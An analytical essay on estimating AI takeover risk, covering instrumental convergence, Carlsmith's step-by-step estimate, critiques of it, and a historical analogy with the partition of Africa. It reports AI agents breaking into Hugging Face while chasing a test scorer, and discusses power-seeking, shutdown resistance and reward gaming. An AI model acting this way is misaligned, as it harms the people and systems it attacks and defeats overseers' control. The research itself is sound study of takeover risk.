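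Having many copies of one AI system may increase the danger to humans, because the copies have the same training and are likely to share the same faults. If one copy would seize power, many might. They might not cooperate, however, since each could want power for itself. Conquistadors sometimes fought each other. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him, and Pizarro's men later fought a civil war.

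The remaining difference is that planning ability may itself supply a motive. According to this idea, usually called instrumental convergence, power is useful for so many goals that agents with very different goals would all seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents would therefore pursue power, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but its defenders often establish only the first.

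Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A system would have to be almost wholly indifferent to such things to accept the ruin of humanity in order to gain power. Ordinary faults in training do not show such indifference. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from what humans intended, but it would not be dangerous. Thorstad also concludes that a leading mathematical theorem about power-seeking does not establish the stronger claim either.

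His bank example shows where he disagrees with the classic argument. Having more ways to rob the bank would not tempt someone who objects to the victims' loss, though it might tempt someone who objects only to breaking locks. So an AI system that could take over easily might still refrain if it cared about what happened to humans. Inhibitions about particular methods would be a weaker safeguard.

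Part of Thorstad's evidence for optimism is less convincing. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could give the right answer to a direct question, but it is weak evidence of how the model would act, just as a minister's speech in favour of free trade is weak evidence of whether he would use military force.

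### Evidence on ability and inclination

Researchers now usually study the two separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, treats loss of control as requiring capability, a harmful propensity and an opportunity, which is close to the annexation formula's capability, motive and access. It judges that current systems pose no immediate risk of loss of control, but finds too little evidence to tell whether and how today's capabilities and propensities would develop into such a risk.

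*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) defines propensities as "how often and why" systems use abilities that undermine human control. It says that evidence of those abilities is growing but that they remain insufficient for loss of control. It cites the February report for this, so it doesn't add independent evidence. An October review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), focuses mainly on capabilities and identifies those that published scenarios treat as necessary. This helps in judging whether takeover is possible, but much less in judging whether any system would attempt it. Even a capability that is necessary in every published scenario may have substitutes nobody has thought of.

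The evidence about motives is thinner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still relies on Rose Hadshar's 2023 conclusion that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by misaligned systems poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and their behaviour gives some evidence about motives. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) for the research organisation METR, found that the agents seemed to be driven mainly by the wish to understand and satisfy the program scoring their test. That aim is narrow and very different from a wish to rule, but it fits the idea that capable systems may do serious harm as a means to an ordinary task, which is the weaker part of the claim that capability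 brings the motive.

Ability alone does not seem to explain who took part. A forum copy of *Brief independent investigation* describes an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. If that agent was as able as the others, something in its motives or situation explains its refusal.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a fuller inquiry into such incidents should ask whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Answering the first question would show how strong the motive was and what was holding it back. Answering the second would help to show whether the motive came with greater ability or from the way the developer trained the agents. If it came from the training, a different method might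 produce equally capable systems without the motive.

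## Reading step-by-step estimates of AI takeover risk as causal claims

Some researchers estimate the risk of AI takeover by dividing it into steps, assigning a probability to each and multiplying the probabilities. Such an estimate is also a causal claim, because it treats the steps as conditions that would together bring about takeover.

The best-known example is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power and escape human control. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how having power over people would affect those plans.

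| Premise | Chance, given the earlier premises | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | Capability |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Opportunity |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | Motive |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Motive and opportunity |
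| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Capability and opportunity |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | A value judgement |

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith called this estimate unstable. With low and high guesses for each premise, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. He later cut the paper to less than half its length for the book *Essays on Longtermism*, as he announced in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, but the argument still covered only the period up to 2070.

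The 2021 estimate is now dated. Companies already sell AI agents that make and carry out plans, and they clearly have an incentive to build better ones. If we treat the first two premises as certain and leave the other four unchanged, the 2021 figures give 10 percent. But the other four need revising too. Carlsmith's 40 percent for premise 3 allowed for as much as fifty years of progress in making systems safe, and systems that arrive decades before 2070 leave much less time for that progress.

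### The premises as conditions

In Mackie's terms, the six premises form one sufficient set, and each is an INUS condition of the catastrophe. A premise is also necessary only if the catastrophe could not happen another way. Carlsmith names some other ways: someone could release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity when there was little money in it. His 5 percent is therefore a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and he would add a percentage point or two for the missing routes.

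The premises fit Mackie's account imperfectly, because several of them are stages of one process. AI systems can't take power from nearly all of humanity without first seeking it on a large scale, so premise 5 implies premise 4, and premises 5 and 6 alone are logically sufficient for the conclusion. To find the causes, we have to ask what would carry the process from one stage to the next. Between premises 4 and 5, it would be people's failure to contain the damage, though Carlsmith expects them to try, by recalling products, passing laws or even agreeing on worldwide bans. Premise 4's threshold of a trillion dollars in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of the end of human power.

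The table labels premise 2 as opportunity because the incentives belong to people, who create the opportunity for takeover by building the systems. The AI systems' own motives first appear in premise 3. A reader who speaks of "the motive for takeover" could easily confuse the two, much as a historian might confuse a rifle manufacturer's wish for sales with a minister's wish to acquire the Congo.

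The percentages don't rank the premises by causal importance either, because halving any one of them halves the overall estimate, whether it starts at 95 percent or 40 percent.

### Steps that share a cause

Suppose that a takeover requires two steps, each with a 30 percent chance. If they are independent, the chance of both is 9 percent. But perhaps both depend on how easy takeover is. In half of the possible worlds it is easy and each step has a 55 percent chance, and in the other half it is hard and each has a 5 percent chance. Each step still has a 30 percent chance overall, but the chance of both is now about 15 percent:

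0.5 × 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.1525

With six such steps the error is far larger. Assuming the steps are independent gives 0.07 percent, while accounting for the shared cause gives 1.4 percent, about nineteen times as much.

Steps can also work against each other. If whatever raises the probability of one step to 55 percent lowers that of the other to 5 percent, the chance of both is about 3 percent, and multiplying 30 percent by 30 percent gives 9 percent, which is too high. Early AI disasters might have this effect, since frightened governments would probably try harder to prevent the next one.

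Carlsmith's method allows for such dependence because he estimates each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. In the example with a shared cause, someone who knows that the first step has happened should put the second at 51 percent rather than 30. Multiplying 0.30 by 0.51 then gives the correct probability that both happen. The arithmetic works for any kind of dependence, provided the forecaster can estimate each step as if the earlier ones had already happened.

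Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and Carlsmith replied point by point. Soares thought that AI systems able to do a trillion dollars of damage would usually be able to go much further. Carlsmith said he had been considering revising premise 5 for this reason. Raising that premise from 40 to 80 percent would by itself have doubled his total to 10 percent.

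The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, to assess the premises. Carlsmith gives their results as of May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Their median estimates for the six premises were 80, 90, 58, 25, 5 and 40 percent, which multiply to about 0.2 percent. When they estimated the conclusion directly, their median was 1 percent.

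We would see that gap if forecasters failed to take the earlier premises fully into account, but using medians can also produce it. Suppose three people estimate two steps at 20 and 90 percent, 90 and 20 percent, and 20 and 20 percent. The median for each step is 20 percent, so the medians multiply to 4 percent. But the three people's own products are 18, 18 and 4 percent, which have a median of 18 percent. A better check is to compare each person's product with their own direct estimate, and the survey did ask about this.

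The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. The two differed most over whether a trillion dollars of damage would escalate into humans losing power. The superforecasters put the probability at 5 percent, and Carlsmith put it at 40 percent. Averaging their overall estimates would hide this disagreement, so a government couldn't use the average to decide which step to study.

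### The multiple stage fallacy

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump about an even chance at each, and so about a 2 percent chance overall. Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this kind of reasoning the multiple stage fallacy.

Soares thinks Carlsmith's estimate is mostly an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near 50 percent, which pushes the total towards 1 in 2ⁿ for n steps. Six steps give 1.6 percent and three give 12.5 percent, so the number of steps can matter more than anything the forecaster knows about AI. Soares thinks the later probabilities should become extreme, because if the first few surprising steps of a story come true, whoever wrote it was probably right about something that drives the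 rest.

His own figures illustrate the problem. He used a three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix and gave the premises 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. With all six premises he got 69 percent. Dividing the same event more finely lowered his estimate by eight points, even though he was guarding against that effect, and he thinks the true figure is higher than either.

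Carlsmith's three-premise version gives about 5 percent, the same as his six-premise version. This agreement isn't reassuring, because he says he tried to keep the two estimates consistent.

His better reply is that some claims do require many things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then, shortly afterwards, being struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Anyone who estimated the probability of this in one step would probably put it far too high. In a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he argues that leaving a claim whole can hide how many conditions it has. So Silver's mistake is not a reason to stop dividing claims into steps.

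Carlsmith suggests making whatever connects the steps a separate premise. Silver, for example, could have first asked whether Trump was a very effective campaigner. In our two-step example, the forecaster would first ask whether takeover is easy, then estimate both steps for each answer and add the results. We reached 15 percent this way.

This remedy works only if someone can identify the common cause. Carlsmith suggests the speed of AI progress and how competently people respond to danger, and he doubts that the difficulty of making AI systems safe has much causal connection with either. But a forecaster's estimates can be connected even when the events have no causal connection. If Yudkowsky turns out to be right about one step, that is some reason to trust him about the next, though his being right causes neither. A forecast should account for this connection, even though it doesn't identify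 a cause that anyone could act on.

### Which side has to get everything right?

Soares also objects that Carlsmith asks how many things must go wrong for catastrophe, when he should ask how many must go right for survival. Soares regards ruin as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures would be enough to cause it. He illustrates this with an example in which survival until 2070 might require at least twenty years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research community. If the chances of these are 50, 75 and 60 percent, humanity's chance of survival is 22.5 percent.

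Mackie's formula fits both kinds of list. A list of steps to catastrophe describes one sufficient set, so the product of their probabilities is a lower bound on the risk. A list of requirements for survival gives an upper bound on the chance of survival, but only if every item is necessary. Carlsmith replies that they may not be. A mediocre research community might solve an easy problem, and people might survive with less than twenty years to prepare. The 22.5 percent estimate leaves out those cases, just as Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate leaves out catastrophes that skip one of his premises.

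*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes a similar complaint, arguing that a decomposition should start from what it takes to reach a lasting state of safety. That would also address the problem with a cut-off date, which is that a takeover in 2071 counts as survival in a forecast that ends in 2070.

Ruin may also be disjunctive because different actors could bring it about. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes five pathways by which AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all humans: killings intended by states, by other institutions, by individuals or by AI systems themselves, and deaths that nobody intends. Humanity has to avoid all five. If each had an independent 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent. But if all five could happen only in the same badly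 governed worlds, the total might be barely above 5 percent. With the individual chances unchanged, a common cause therefore raises the chance that several things all happen and lowers the chance that at least one does. People who correct for this in arguments against catastrophe should also do so when arguing that catastrophe has many routes.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival and describe four ways to achieve it. They treat these as layers of protection, any one of which is enough:

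- Technical plateau: science never produces extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would produce it.
- Alignment: powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

The plateaus remove the capability, alignment removes the motive and oversight removes the opportunity. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk by multiplying together each layer's probability of failing, given that the earlier layers have failed. They argue that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in the survival stories to rule out a significant risk.

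Like other step-by-step estimates, the four-layer method treats catastrophe as a conjunction, since all four layers must fail. If each layer has a 50 percent chance of failing, the risk is about 6 percent, and if each has a 90 percent chance, it is about 66 percent. Here too, someone who wants to seem moderate will choose numbers near 50 percent and get a low total. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) praises the approach because it starts by assuming destruction and then looks for ways out. Starting there may make optimists state what they are relying on, but it cannot change the probability.

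The results are also hard to compare with Carlsmith's. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, long enough for a small annual risk to add up. An annual risk of 1 in 2,000 becomes 63 percent over 2,000 years. Their definition of destruction includes the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but excludes a world in which AI systems govern and leave people a good deal of personal freedom. Carlsmith would probably count at least some such worlds as disempowerment.

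A more recent analysis, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), rejects the idea of a single product of capability, autonomy and access for every kind of catastrophe. It divides the total in two:

risk = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

E is a permanent existential outcome and C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused through AI. E can also happen without C, for example if humans gradually and permanently lose control without any great disaster. In a made-up example, C has a 20 percent chance and leads to E a quarter of the time, while E has a 3 percent chance if C doesn't happen. The total risk of E is then 7.4 percent, with 5 percent coming through C and 2.4 percent without it. A chain of steps that included C would miss the 2.4 percent, which is about a third of the total.

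### Thorstad on the power-seeking premise

Premises 3 and 4 depend on a strong form of instrumental convergence, in which many kinds of agent would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and considers it unproven.

A system could go that far because it is indifferent to people, or because it wants something else so much that human disempowerment hardly matters by comparison. Thorstad finds neither fault in the known examples of training gone wrong, many of which involve very simple systems. In one, an agent rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see learned to put a bucket over its head.

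A theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) might seem to fill the gap. They consider every possible way to rearrange the values an agent places on various outcomes. In most of these arrangements, the agent does best by keeping its options open. Being shut down leaves it with only one outcome, so in most arrangements the agent avoids it.

Thorstad replies that counting rearrangements shows little about what a real agent wants. A man who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her also has the option of blackmailing or murdering her. Once these crimes are counted, most rearrangements of his values favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. Thorstad then imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would go there, and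 the danger would be easy to remove. If that seems absurd, counting options is a poor guide to what agents will do. He also criticises a theorem by Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen in an earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

He adds that resistance to shutdown belongs to a different step of the argument. A system that already wants to disempower humanity would have reason to resist shutdown, which helps explain why people might fail to stop it. This supports premise 5, but it doesn't show that systems will want to disempower humanity.

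These objections show that the leading arguments fail to prove Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. But Carlsmith gave premise 4 a probability of 65 percent, and an estimate like that doesn't require proof. The objections are a good reason to lower his estimates, though they don't establish by how much.

A reader who lowers Carlsmith's estimates could easily count the same doubt twice. Suppose a reader persuaded by Thorstad cuts premises 3 and 4 to 10 percent each, which lowers Carlsmith's total to 0.2 percent. But premise 4 assumes that premise 3 is true, and if it is true, the reader's doubt about power-seeking was probably mistaken. Premise 4 should then stay near its old value of 65 percent. If only premise 3 is cut, the total is 1.3 percent, more than six times as high. Thorstad avoids this mistake because he doesn't multiply the probabilities, but he restates the premises as unconditional claims,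 and their probabilities should not be multiplied in that form.

### Forecasting the partition of Africa from 1870

A forecaster in 1870 could have estimated the chance that European powers would hold nearly all of Africa by 1914 in the same way. Quinine was in use by then, and European armies were adopting breech-loading rifles. But few governments showed much interest in the interior, and in 1865 a committee of the House of Commons had advised Britain to prepare to leave most of its West African settlements. The forecaster might have written down six steps, with something like these invented probabilities:

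| Step | Judged alone | Given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Europeans can keep garrisons alive in the tropical interior | 80% | 80% |
| Their weapons give them a decisive advantage | 70% | 80% |
| Several powers want large inland territories | 40% | 50% |
| Their governments pay for conquest or tolerate officers who start it | 40% | 80% |
| The powers divide the land without a war that stops them | 50% | 60% |
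| Nearly all African states fail to keep them out | 40% | 80% |
| All six | 2% | 12% |

The steps were connected, but the first column treats them as independent. Better medicine and weapons made conquest cheaper, so governments were more willing to pay for it. An advantage in weapons also made African resistance more likely to fail. Allowing for these connections would have made the estimated probability nearly seven times as high.

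Even 12 percent would have been too low an estimate of the whole risk, because it covers only one route to conquest. The French took much of West Africa with African soldiers, so garrisons of healthy Europeans were not strictly necessary. A government did not have to want the Congo either, because King Leopold could claim it for himself, a possibility hardly anyone would have listed in 1870.

Multiplying could also have given too high a figure. Rivalry between European powers made each want more territory, but it also made war between them more likely. Suppose strong and weak rivalry were equally likely. Under strong rivalry there was a 70 percent chance that several powers would want the interior and a 20 percent chance that they would divide it peacefully. Under weak rivalry the chances were 10 and 80 percent. The overall chances are then 40 and 50 percent, as in the first column. Multiplying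 them gives 20 percent, but the true chance of both steps is 11 percent.

A forecaster who listed the requirements for African independence could have made a bigger mistake by treating alternative routes to independence as joint requirements. She might have thought that independence required African states to have modern rifles, Britain and France to stay on the coast, and no new power to join in. If each condition had an independent 50 percent chance, independence would have had a 12.5 percent chance and partition 87.5 percent. But Ethiopia beat Italy with rifles even though the Europeans had not stayed on the coast, and if they had all stayed there, nobody would have needed rifles to resist them. If either rifles alone or the other two conditions together would have been enough, the same figures put the chance of partition at 37.5 percent.

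The fact that Africa was partitioned doesn't show that 87.5 percent was the best forecast, since events with a 12 percent chance also happen. To judge the methods, a historian would have to apply them to other places that European powers might have divided, such as China, Persia and Siam, and count how often each method was right. A method that predicted partition for all of them would look much worse than it does for Africa alone. Nobody can check forecasts of AI takeover this way, because there are no past cases in which a takeover could have happened.
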